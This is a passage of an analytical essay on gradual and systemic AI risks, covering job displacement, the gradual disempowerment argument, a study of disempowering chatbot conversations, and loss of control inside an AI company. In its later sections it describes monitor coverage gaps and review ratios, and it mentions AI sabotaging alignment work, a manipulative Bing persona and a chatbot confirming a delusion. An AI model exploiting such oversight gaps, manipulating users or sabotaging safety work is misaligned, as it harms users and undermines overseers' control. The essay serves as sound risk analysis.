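Mass job losses could set off a wider economic crisis if people who lose their wages spend less and other firms then lose customers. Suppose 10% of national income shifts from workers, who spend 90% of what they earn, to the owners of AI companies, who spend half. Consumption then falls by 4% of national income. Unless somebody else spends that money, firms will cut more jobs, including jobs that AI can't do.

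Many economists would answer that when workers who lose their jobs spend less, somebody else usually spends more. Owners can invest their profits, and investment in AI is already supporting manufacturing jobs, according to Rainey. Central banks can also cut interest rates to encourage spending. Barr expects the AI boom to push interest rates up, which would leave more room to cut them in a downturn. However, he also warns that monetary policy can't fix a lasting mismatch between workers and jobs, and that policymakers may struggle to distinguish such a mismatch from an ordinary slump.

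The Fed chair described a scenario in which automation raises growth but also pushes unemployment above its healthy level, according to EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026). In another scenario, AI disappoints investors, stock prices fall and unemployment rises further, but the cause would be a burst bubble rather than wide use of AI.

Displacement would also strain public finances, because tax revenue would fall while more people needed help. More than four fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which fall largely on wages. Suppose wages are 60% of national income and the government taxes them at 25%, while it taxes profits and other capital income at 15%. Revenue is then 21% of national income. If wages fall to 30% of national income, revenue falls to 18%.

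In this example, revenue would return to its old level if AI raised national income by 17%. A government could also tax capital more, though companies can move profits abroad more easily than workers can move. Reuters notes that the share of American output going to workers reached a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, but that share had been falling since early this century, long before generative AI.

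This reply is weaker for countries that would lose the wages without gaining the profits. Outsourcing companies in the Philippines employ well over a million people in call centers and similar work. If American and European firms replaced these workers with AI, most of the gains would go to foreign firms and their customers, and the Philippine government could tax little of those gains. Wealthy countries have rarely compensated workers in other countries for such losses.

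Economists also point out that automation makes goods cheaper, so even people whose wages stagnate can buy more. Trade with China also lowered prices, and Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager estimated that this was worth about $400,000 a year to American consumers for each job the trade displaced. But people need an income to benefit from lower prices, and AI may do little to reduce the cost of housing, since the supply of land often limits how much can be built.

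### Lasting local decline

Trade with China caused the best-documented recent case of displacement that workers could not adjust to. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, American imports of Chinese goods grew rapidly. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that the United States lost 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs to this competition between 1999 and 2011.

That was less than 2% of the country's jobs over 12 years, or about 17,000 a month at the higher estimate. In the unemployment formula, a loss of that size raises the national rate by about 0.04 percentage points, which is too little to notice. The damage was severe because the losses were concentrated in a limited number of places, such as furniture towns in North Carolina and Tennessee. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the shock had leveled off by about 2010, but that employment rates in the hardest-hit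 areas were still depressed in 2019. Few workers had moved away, and an earlier study found that government payments had replaced only about a tenth of the household earnings lost.

Other economists dispute how bad the overall effect was. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that growth in service jobs, often in other regions, offset much of the loss in manufacturing. More recently, Autor and his colleagues found that total employment in exposed areas eventually recovered, but mostly because young people and new arrivals took service jobs, often at low pay. The former factory workers mostly did not share in the recovery.

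Job losses from AI may not be concentrated in the same way. Many exposed jobs are in large cities with varied economies, and office workers tend to be better educated and more willing to move than factory workers. But moving helps only if there are jobs elsewhere. A laid-off furniture maker could in principle find work in a region with other industries, while an accountant may find that firms everywhere have adopted the same software.

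New kinds of jobs have appeared in the past, which is the best reason to expect employment to recover in the long run. Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. But that change took nearly 80 years. A worker who loses her job at 50 has perhaps 15 years to adapt, and Barr calls the record of helping such workers "not encouraging".

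### Political breakdown

High unemployment has sometimes helped destroy a democracy. About six million Germans were registered as unemployed in early 1932, and the Nazis became the largest party in parliament that summer. Many of the unemployed turned to the Communists, so their votes don't fully explain the connection. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found that Nazi support grew more in places where the government's tax increases and spending cuts hit harder, which suggests that the response to the crisis mattered as well as the crisis itself.

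Most democracies have survived comparable unemployment, so it is far from enough to cause political breakdown. The American rate reached about 25% in 1933, and voters chose a government that expanded relief and later created unemployment insurance. Greece and Spain had rates above 25% in 2013 and remained democracies, though they had help from the rest of Europe.

Smaller shocks can still change politics. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found that areas more exposed to Chinese imports moved toward more extreme candidates for Congress and toward the Republicans in the 2016 presidential election. According to Reuters, a backlash against the rapid construction of AI infrastructure helped swing the November 2026 US midterm elections, before AI had displaced many workers. Such a swing can be healthy, because it gives politicians a reason to act while most people still have jobs.

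Redistribution could interrupt this chain of events at almost any point, and governments have shown they can do it quickly. When the pandemic pushed American unemployment to nearly 15% in April 2020, Congress sent cash to most households and increased unemployment benefits. By the official measure that counts such aid, poverty fell that year from about 12% to 9%. But nearly everyone saw the pandemic as temporary and nobody's fault. Voters may be less willing to support a growing number of people for decades, and a wealthy minority that owns the AI companies would have the money and the motive to resist.

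Job losses would end in catastrophe only if governments failed to support people for years and the political damage outlasted the unemployment. A new government can restore benefits soon after an election, but free elections are much harder to restore once a leader who came to power in the crisis has abolished them, especially if the state by then no longer depends on its citizens' work and taxes.

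## Gradual disempowerment, premise by premise

People who lose their jobs to AI lose their income. If enough of them do, they also lose leverage, because employers and governments no longer need them. Gradual disempowerment could begin this way even if no AI system rebelled and nobody seized power. Unlike Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, it needs no final shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the idea and gave it its most detailed defense. CBS News has since brought the idea to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026).

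The argument consists of six claims, which 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by a nonprofit that gives career advice, also sets out:

1. Economies, states and cultures roughly serve human interests.
2. They do so partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human labor and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both the control and the dependence weaken.
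4. Where existing incentives reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A failure in one system makes failures in the others more likely.
6. People could end up permanently without influence, which would be an existential catastrophe and might lead to extinction.

Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the whole argument only about a 26% chance. But the claims are not equally doubtful, and most objections target just one of them.

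### Why institutions serve people

Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, because the word "roughly" qualifies it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that governments wage wars and companies pollute, but points out that the human population has grown and that people have become richer and live longer.

The second claim is more controversial. Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. In his view, countries that educated people and gave them political power built better armies and more productive economies.

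Some history supports him. In 1918, after conscripting millions of men, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, security forces did not fire on about 70,000 protesters, and East Germany's government fell within weeks.

But being needed is not enough to ensure good treatment, since Stalin's Soviet Union depended on its workers and soldiers and still starved millions. It also doesn't seem to be necessary in every case. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a war to fight, and rich democracies support pensioners who will never work again, although pensioners can vote and most workers expect to become pensioners.

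Oil states are a better test, because a government that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens' work and taxes less. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed countries over a longer period and found that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is one. Perhaps good institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needed its citizens as soldiers, officials and workers, so its case doesn't show what would happen if a state needed people for almost nothing.

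### Work, spending and ownership

Kulveit and colleagues point out that labor receives about 60% of American GDP (the official series mentioned earlier gives a smaller share) and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms therefore have to offer people something in return for their work, and they earn most of their money by making what people want. Wages also pay for much of that spending. If AI did most of the work, a growing part of the economy might consist of companies selling chips, electricity and software to one another.

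So far there is no sign of displacement on that scale. But unlike earlier machines, AI can replace thinking as well as physical work. A company can also copy a trained model in minutes, while raising and educating a new worker takes about twenty years.

People can lose influence in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, their share of wealth and power shrinks, though they may live better than ever. This would happen if people own all wealth today and total wealth grows by 20% a year, but some of the gains go to AI-run organizations that nobody effectively controls. People's own wealth would then grow more slowly than the total, and their share would fall. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need or change their situation.

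| Yearly growth of people's wealth | Their wealth after 50 years | Their share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9,100 times as much | 100% |
| 19% | 6,000 times as much | 66% |
| 15% | 1,080 times as much | 12% |
| 10% | 117 times as much | 1.3% |

Even in the last row, people are very rich by today's standards. But the supply of some things, such as land, is nearly fixed. If the price of land rises as fast as total wealth, people with 1.3% of the wealth can afford only 1.3% of the land. They could have more gadgets and medicine than they could use and still lose the fields that grow their food. So a relative loss can turn into an absolute one if AI-run organizations compete with people for the same scarce resources.

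In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, questions whether people's wealth would grow more slowly. He accepts that people might stop earning wages but argues that income would then go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earned wages, competition among easily copied workers could push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax those wages at more than 50%. People wouldn't have to be skilled investors, because their own AI systems could invest for them.

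Defenders of the argument reply that much of the growth in a changing economy comes from new firms that outsiders can't easily buy into. That is true, but these barriers mostly favor some people over others, and there is no obvious reason why AI systems would get past them more easily than people do. A better reply is that people can own a company without controlling it. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that overrules its AI's advice and sees the share price plummet. The shareholders would still collect dividends but have little say over what the company did.

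The European aristocracy is a popular precedent. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and firm control of politics, but within about 150 years they had lost their dominance in most industrial countries. Many of their descendants are still rich, which supports Davidson's side of the debate, and many others lost their land through revolution or war rather than competition. The precedent shows that owning the old economy's main asset doesn't guarantee control of the new one. But it was other people who overtook the landowners, so the precedent can't show that owners would lose out to machines.

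Davidson's objection seems right, but only for people who own assets. The poorer half of American households holds roughly 2.5% of household wealth. Davidson accepts that the same forces push strongly toward a concentration of economic power. People without assets would depend on the state to share the proceeds, and even the owners would depend on it to enforce their property rights.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

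According to Kulveit and colleagues, states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that their citizens were represented. Part of the reason is that citizens could no longer do much damage by refusing to cooperate. Suppose labor produces 60% of a country's output and half of all workers go on strike. If output falls in proportion, the country loses 30% of it, so the government would gain by ending the strike with concessions that cost 10% of output. If labor produces only 10% of output, the same strike costs 5%, and the government is better off waiting than making those concessions.

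Autonomous weapons could have a similar effect on the state's use of force. A government that sends soldiers against a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, but drones would follow orders unless somebody had designed them not to.

Elections would still give people explicit control, but an elected government can use that control only if officials can carry out its decisions. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which officials no longer understand the AI systems behind key services well enough to change what those systems do. A new minister could then issue an order that nobody knew how to implement. Elections might make less and less difference, even if voters kept every formal right.

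### Culture and what people want

The beliefs, stories and habits that make up a culture change partly by selection, as some spread and others die out. Cultures that ruined the people who practiced them have tended to disappear along with their communities. This check on harmful cultures would weaken if societies no longer needed productive people, which Davidson considers one of the paper's best points. A belief system that left its followers idle and isolated could then keep spreading.

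*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes three ways AI could displace people in culture: by making the content, by deciding who sees it, and by becoming the partner people talk through their beliefs with. Sahoo's main worry is that cultural disempowerment makes itself hard to notice. Workers notice when they can't find a job, but people may feel no loss if their culture has changed what they want.

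One of his examples is "Sydney", a volatile and manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News reports and social media posts about it were likely to end up in later models' training data, and researchers could prompt models from other companies to behave similarly. The case shows how AI-generated culture can feed back into AI. It also shows that people can intervene, since Microsoft limited conversation length within days of the first reports.

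Davidson objects that as long as people have the money, they will decide which culture sells. People whom AI exploits would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. A fair reply is that culture shapes what consumers want, but this can easily become impossible to test. If discontent is evidence of disempowerment and contentment is evidence that people have failed to notice it, no observation could count against the theory. The theory needs some independent sign, such as regret, that AI is leading people away from their own values.

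### What real conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such signs in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic or their actions conflict with their own values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the study mostly measured the potential for situational disempowerment.

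One AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe ratings were most common for beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's delusion about being under surveillance. These made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for value judgments and for actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

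Some conversations contained evidence that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. The study found no confirmed distortion of value judgments. These figures could easily be too low, because people who regret taking advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

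Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was much more common in conversations about personal matters. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about healthcare, but in less than 1% of those about software. At a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, severe potential involving beliefs alone would appear in 76,000 of them.

The rates are approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Small errors also matter a great deal when the problem is this rare. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, false alarms would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%.

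Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially after May 2025. A shift toward personal topics can't fully explain the increase, since the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. But the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, so it isn't clear that the average conversation got worse.

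The ratings are most relevant to Davidson's argument about demand. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. When they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, their ratings were well below average. Consumer demand therefore seems to discourage harm that people notice while encouraging some harm that they miss. This partly supports Sahoo's worry, though a thumbs-up records how someone felt at the time, and they might think differently a year later.

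None of this shows that humanity is losing control of its institutions. The study covers one company's chatbot and examines conversations one at a time. It also has no human baseline, so nobody knows whether Claude tells people that their partners are toxic more often than friends do, or gives false reassurance more often than horoscopes do. More fundamentally, situational disempowerment is different from the loss of leverage that Kulveit's argument describes. A citizen could have accurate beliefs, act on her own values and still live under a government that ignores her. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two could be linked, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the AI distorted the values in the team's work. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

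### Would aligned AI prevent this?

The fourth claim is that AI would make existing bad incentives worse. A media company that profits from addictive content already has a reason to produce it, but its employees may object, leak documents or quit. An AI system that faithfully maximizes viewing time would do none of these. In the scenario that 80,000 Hours describes, the first firms and politicians to adopt AI gain power, which encourages their competitors to follow. People notice only later that the systems are pursuing proxies for success that differ from what is good for humans.

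Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment depends on misalignment. If AI systems really served their users, they would truthfully warn leaders who were about to lose control. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most, and he doubts that they would compete until they lost their own power when AI could help them cooperate. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone is still disempowered is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

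He also doubts that slightly misaligned AI would stay that way, because companies would put millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Systems aligned well enough to help would keep improving one another's alignment. Any that were misaligned enough to sabotage the work would pose the more familiar danger of an AI takeover. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as a risk between these extremes, where AI neither seeks power nor fully represents people's interests.

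Defenders reply that it matters whom the AI is aligned with. A company's AI could do exactly what the company wants, and a government's AI could serve the government as an institution rather than any person in it. The people in charge might gradually become figureheads, like the British monarch, who doesn't choose the policies the government carries out in his name. But British kings did not lose their power by quietly delegating it. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II fled the country.

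Davidson also makes the best case he can for the other side. In it, about twenty companies develop frontier AI and hundreds more adapt it for particular customers. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and give them an advantage over other people, so companies invest less in honesty. People who have handed control to AI adopt beliefs that justify this, such as the belief that an AI's own projects are as worthwhile as anyone else's. Those who stay cautious deploy less AI and slowly fall behind. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected.

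He is probably right that the paper says too little about how presidents and chief executives would lose power. But the outcome he considers more likely, permanent control of everything by a small elite, would also be a catastrophe for nearly everyone.

### Reinforcing and resisting feedback

The fifth claim is that a loss in one system is likely to spread to the others. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a society that tries to use the state to protect people's economic position. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use their growing wealth to influence legislation and public opinion, which would make them wealthier still.

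Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both this account and Kasirzadeh's include feedback that reinforces the risk but none that counteracts it. He finds it implausible that society would offer no meaningful opposition. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier generations of workers. People also tend to resist when they feel something is taking away their freedom to choose.

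He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger social protection than the United States, and China's Communist Party can control deployment directly, so a uniform slide into disempowerment seems unlikely to him. If people resisted AI, those whose jobs depended on it would have reason to defend it. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could by itself cause enough upheaval to redirect its development, which he calls a "social singularity".

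This is a valuable correction, but the charge is slightly too strong. Kulveit's team does ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answers "not necessarily". The historical examples also partly support their case, because resistance has worked best when the people resisting were needed, and gradual disempowerment would make people less needed. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and made breaking textile machines punishable by death. The writers won limits on the use of AI because studios still needed scripts.

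A simple model with invented numbers combines both points. Let x be the share of their former influence that people have lost. Suppose reinforcing feedback increases the loss at a rate of 10% a year, while resistance reduces it at 12% a year when people still have nearly all their influence, and by less as they lose it:

dx/dt = (0.10 − 0.12 × (1 − x)) × x

In this model, people recover if they have lost less than a sixth of their influence, because resistance restores it faster than it is lost. Beyond a sixth, the loss keeps growing. Any small loss looks like the start of a collapse if resistance is left out, as Jedlička says it is in the gradual scenarios, while a collapse looks impossible if resistance is assumed to stay as strong as it is today. Nobody has measured either rate, so the model can't show where the real threshold is, or whether there is one.

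Jedlička acknowledges that the gradual scenarios could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a failed uprising might entrench the existing order for decades. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves this time just because they often have before.

### Permanent loss and peaceful decline

The sixth claim is that AI could remove the ways human influence has often recovered after a collapse. Dictators die, armies change sides, and modern economies need educated people, who are hard to govern by force alone. But software doesn't age, and a state that needed neither soldiers nor workers would have less to fear from them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that humanity has no central authority that could notice the problem and reverse course. It describes human control as the collective ability to set and reset goals, so people could lose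 the ability to decide what they want as well as the ability to get it.

The step from lost influence to extinction is the least certain part of the argument. Keeping everyone alive would cost very little in an economy thousands of times the size of today's. People would be in danger only if the organizations that controlled land and energy had a more profitable use for those resources, and nobody was left who could stop the organizations.

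Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, questions whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad. The aristocracy lost power as other people became richer, and few people now regret it. Many aristocrats didn't become poorer, because economic growth isn't zero-sum. People could likewise own property, trade with AI systems and live well under laws that protected them, much as retirees live comfortably without working. He argues that each individual is already helpless against the combined power of everyone else, and that the law usually provides enough protection. Davidson goes further in one respect, suggesting that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake because human decision-makers can be so selfish and incompetent.

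The comparison with retirees leaves out much of what protects them. They vote, they have working relatives, and the judges and police officers who enforce their rights expect to retire too. AI systems would never become human, so they would lack that reason to uphold laws that favored people. Barnett's future would be stable only if AI systems had another reason, such as values that people had built into them.

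He also argues on moral grounds that if AI systems have experiences and interests of their own, people should be no more troubled by their growing influence than by children growing up and taking over from their parents. But nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that AI without conscious experience could gradually replace humanity, leaving nobody to enjoy what the new economy produced.

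## How far these risks depend on frontier capability after all

The full version of gradual disempowerment requires machines that can replace people almost everywhere, so it looks like a risk of frontier capability. A skeptic could say something similar about the other cases, since hospitals would never depend on a shared model that couldn't read a scan. The hold-one-fixed test, which stops either the frontier or use at its December 2026 level, helps show how far this objection goes.

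### Gate, amplifier and remedy

Adoption depends on capability because people don't leave work to a system that can't do it. A small improvement can matter a great deal if it makes a system good enough to be left with the work. Andre Infante's essay *When Will AI Transform the Economy?* gives the example of driverless cars. A car that still needs a safety driver saves almost no labor, however well it drives. Once the company can remove the driver, it can run a fleet around the clock at very low labor cost. If one remote worker can watch 20 cars, labor per car falls by 95%.

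Once a model is good enough for a task, people can delegate the task to it, but they may choose not to. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Use can also keep spreading for decades even if models don't improve further.

More capable models increase these risks if they behave more alike, as Ross and colleagues found in trading scenarios, and reduce them if they make fewer errors. Ross and colleagues point out that both effects act on the shared part of the variance, ρσ², because more similar behavior raises the correlation ρ and fewer errors lower the error variance σ². They add that standard benchmarks measure neither quantity.

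A correlation can't exceed 1, so if ρ starts at 0.4, its rise can multiply the shared variance by at most 2.5. A fall of more than 60% in σ² will always outweigh that. Better models should therefore usually reduce the risk if people keep using them for the same decisions, but people tend to delegate more to better models. In the table, human errors are independent and occur 10% of the time, while the AI's errors are fully shared, which is an extreme assumption.

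| | Older model | Newer model, same use | Newer model, wider use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions left to AI | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that the model fails | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Average share of wrong decisions | 10% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| Share of wrong decisions when the model fails | 19% | 19% | 82% |

If use stays the same, the better model only makes the bad outcome rarer. Wider use still means far fewer errors on average, but a failure then affects most of the country's decisions. The correlation is the same in every column, so the larger failure comes entirely from the extra delegation.

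### Verdicts on the four cases

| Risk | Frontier stops, use spreads | Use stops, frontier advances | Both advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated failure | Could become catastrophic if people can no longer take over | About the same, or lower as errors become rarer | Could become catastrophic, with rarer but larger failures |
| Herding in finance | Worse crashes, but a lasting catastrophe is unlikely | Little change | Faster crashes, still mostly recoverable |
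| Job losses | Serious, but probably not catastrophic | Few further losses | Could become catastrophic if displacement is fast |
| Gradual disempowerment | Partial loss of influence, probably reversible | Little further loss by this route | Could become catastrophic |

Correlated failure depends least on further progress. A shared fault could be disastrous even if AI didn't do most of a country's work, as long as it made decisions that other work depends on, such as which patients need urgent care or how to balance a power grid. Many of these decisions are within reach of today's models. If frontier progress stopped, engineers would have more time to find a model's flaws, but attackers would also have more time to study it, and staff would be more likely to forget how to work without it.

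Herding doesn't require much intelligence either, since portfolio insurance caused it with only a formula. Today's models are capable enough to make herding worse if many funds let them trade. Language models rarely trade autonomously now, so better models would have little effect on markets if use stayed at its present level. Herding is rated less than catastrophic here because central banks can usually interrupt a crash, not because the models are too weak to cause one.

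For jobs, frontier capability matters much more. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who assumes that AI will automate only easy tasks for the foreseeable future, with Anton Korinek, who expects it to move gradually to harder ones. Stopping frontier progress would in effect guarantee Acemoglu's assumption, though today's agents can do many tasks that would not have counted as easy a few years ago.

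Suppose the models of December 2026 could eventually eliminate 30% of jobs, and employers created as many elsewhere. By the earlier formula, unemployment would be about 5.5% if the shift took twenty years, compared with 5.1% without AI. If it took five years and work became harder to find, unemployment would be about 9%, as in a severe recession but well below the level of the Great Depression.

Wages might even rise. In the simplified version of Korinek and Suh's model, the wage was 4.7 times its original level when machines could do 70% of tasks. If automation stopped there and machine capacity then grew tenfold, the wage would rise to about 10 times its original level, because human labor would still limit production. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) points out that software spending is only about 2% of the American economy, so even if software were free, other constraints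 would still limit growth in most of the economy. A higher average wage wouldn't help people who lose their jobs and can't move into the work that remains. But if frontier capability stopped advancing, that would rule out a permanent collapse in wages.

### How much influence today's models could take away

Kulveit and colleagues say the loss of human influence would come from "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions". The models of December 2026 don't meet that condition. They can do much of the work of programmers and analysts, but not most of the work of nurses, builders or police officers.

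The earlier strike example gives a rough idea of how far today's models are from removing workers' leverage. In it, half of all workers strike, and the government gains by conceding as long as labor produces more than 20% of output. If labor's share starts at 60%, AI would have to replace two thirds of it before the strike lost its force. If AI replaced only one third, the strike would still cut output by 20%. But workers in the most automated occupations could lose nearly all their leverage much sooner, and other workers might not strike on their behalf.

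Surveillance is probably where today's models could do the most damage. In 1989, East Germany's secret police needed roughly 90,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informants to watch 16 million people. A language model can already read messages and summarize what they reveal about the sender, so a government with access to its citizens' communications could do much of this work with far fewer people. The government would still need police and soldiers to act on what it learned, and they could refuse.

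The evidence on culture is harder to interpret. Sahoo argues that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalized politics and changed election results, using AI that was primitive by current standards. If so, AI became capable enough to influence culture years ago. But the size of the effect is disputed. In an experiment published in 2023, researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election and found no significant change in polarization. The experiment could have missed slow effects, or effects on a whole society, since everyone else kept the usual feed.

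People could also lose influence while they still seem to be in charge. Sharma and colleagues worry about teams of people and AI, which can be built with today's models, so important work could drift away from human values even though a person signs off on it.

Another mechanism depends on expectations. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people and firms will invest less in human skills they expect AI to replace, even before it can replace them. If everyone knew that AI capabilities had stopped advancing, this effect would weaken, and students would have good reason to train for the work AI still couldn't do. But nobody can be sure where progress will end, so the decline in training could begin with today's models and continue through a pause in frontier development.

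The main reason to doubt that today's models could cause a permanent loss of human influence is that people could probably reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki say that permanent disempowerment requires losing influence and permanently having no realistic way to restore it, so dependence alone isn't enough. As long as a state needs human soldiers, technicians and nurses, those people have some means of demanding influence back. Today's models could plausibly make some dictatorships more durable and some occupations powerless, but the full catastrophe depends on further progress at the frontier.

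### Misuse and loss of control

The two-track view's claim that some risks depend on frontier capability is most convincing for risks from a single attacker or an uncontrollable AI. Even these risks depend partly on what people do with AI, but the number of everyday users is a poor measure of that. Access, permissions and the volume of activity matter more.

An attacker needs access to a capable model. Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model matched a score on a common index that a publicly available closed model had first reached three months earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind. On Epoch AI's own index, the average lag since January 2026 is four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Companies may also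 have stronger models that they haven't released.

If frontier development stopped now and these lags held, anyone could download a model as good as today's best public one by about March 2027, or by autumn on the most cautious estimate. A pause would therefore not stop access to current capabilities from spreading, though it would prevent attackers from gaining capabilities that nobody has yet.

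The harm also depends on what attackers can reach. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet shipped them to users. The number of people at risk then depends on how many use the browser and how quickly they get the update, not on further progress in AI.

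Attackers can adopt AI tools without the organizational delays that often hold defenders back. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals and power grids among those that currently lack adequate protection. Slow adoption can therefore make misuse worse. If a hospital takes five years to adopt tools that find its security flaws, and criminals adopt similar tools in a week, faster adoption by the hospital would make its patients safer.

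Loss of control depends more on how much access and authority people give AI. A misaligned model with no access to money, code or other computers can do much less harm than one with permission to change its own developer's systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how companies divide their computing power. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, but did not work fully autonomously in any part of it.

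Anthropic counts AI as leading a task when it does most of the work from general instructions and people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from below 1% six months earlier, in February. The estimate is based on about 15,000 tasks from internal records. One Claude model studied how people had done the tasks, and another assigned the ratings. The rise is too large to be a small rating error, though a company's own AI is not an ideal judge of how much the company relies on it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the step from collaborating to leading matters because AI then makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

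Rare failures matter more as the number of decisions grows. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and together they made more than a billion decisions. If one decision in a billion led to a serious loss of control, a company at that scale would have about a 63% chance of at least one such event each month. Automated checks screen every action, and in August they blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000.

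Human attention doesn't grow at the same rate as agent activity. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If activity grew tenfold with no extra reviewers, they would review one in 20,000. Safety then depends on whether the software ranks the 50 transcripts that most need human review first. If the software runs on a model similar to the agents', it may have the same blind spots.

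A single company could lose control of its AI agents even if the rest of the world barely used AI. The Decoder describes Anthropic's fear that rare misalignment could compound as AI systems build their successors, until people lose control of them. That risk combines frontier capability with very heavy delegation to AI in a few places, so counting adopters across the economy would miss it.

### How use and capability speed each other up

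Frontier models are expensive to develop, and wide use helps pay for them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that only real revenue from AI brings in more investment. That is probably true in the long run, but investors have also funded progress well before the revenue arrived. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion on revenue of about $3.7 billion. Investment based on expected use can therefore advance frontier capability even when actual use is still modest.

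Better models then attract more users. Suppose a 10% increase in revenue pays for improvements that bring in another 5%, which pays for improvements that bring in another 2.5%, and so on. Revenue eventually rises by 20%. The loop also works in reverse, so a rule or scandal that reduced use could slow frontier progress. Competition from downloadable models may weaken the loop and slow frontier progress, because a company has only a few months to charge high prices for a capability before customers can get something similar elsewhere. But that competition may also speed up diffusion, because cheaper models spread faster.

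AI companies' own use of AI creates a shorter loop that doesn't need outside customers. An independent analysis reported by AP (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The work that Claude leads can't explain this by itself. If that work made up 26% of development time and Claude cut that to zero, the remaining 74% would limit the speedup to 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. The rest would have to come from work that people and Claude do together, or from other causes such as more staff and computing power. Outsiders can't easily check the explanation, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

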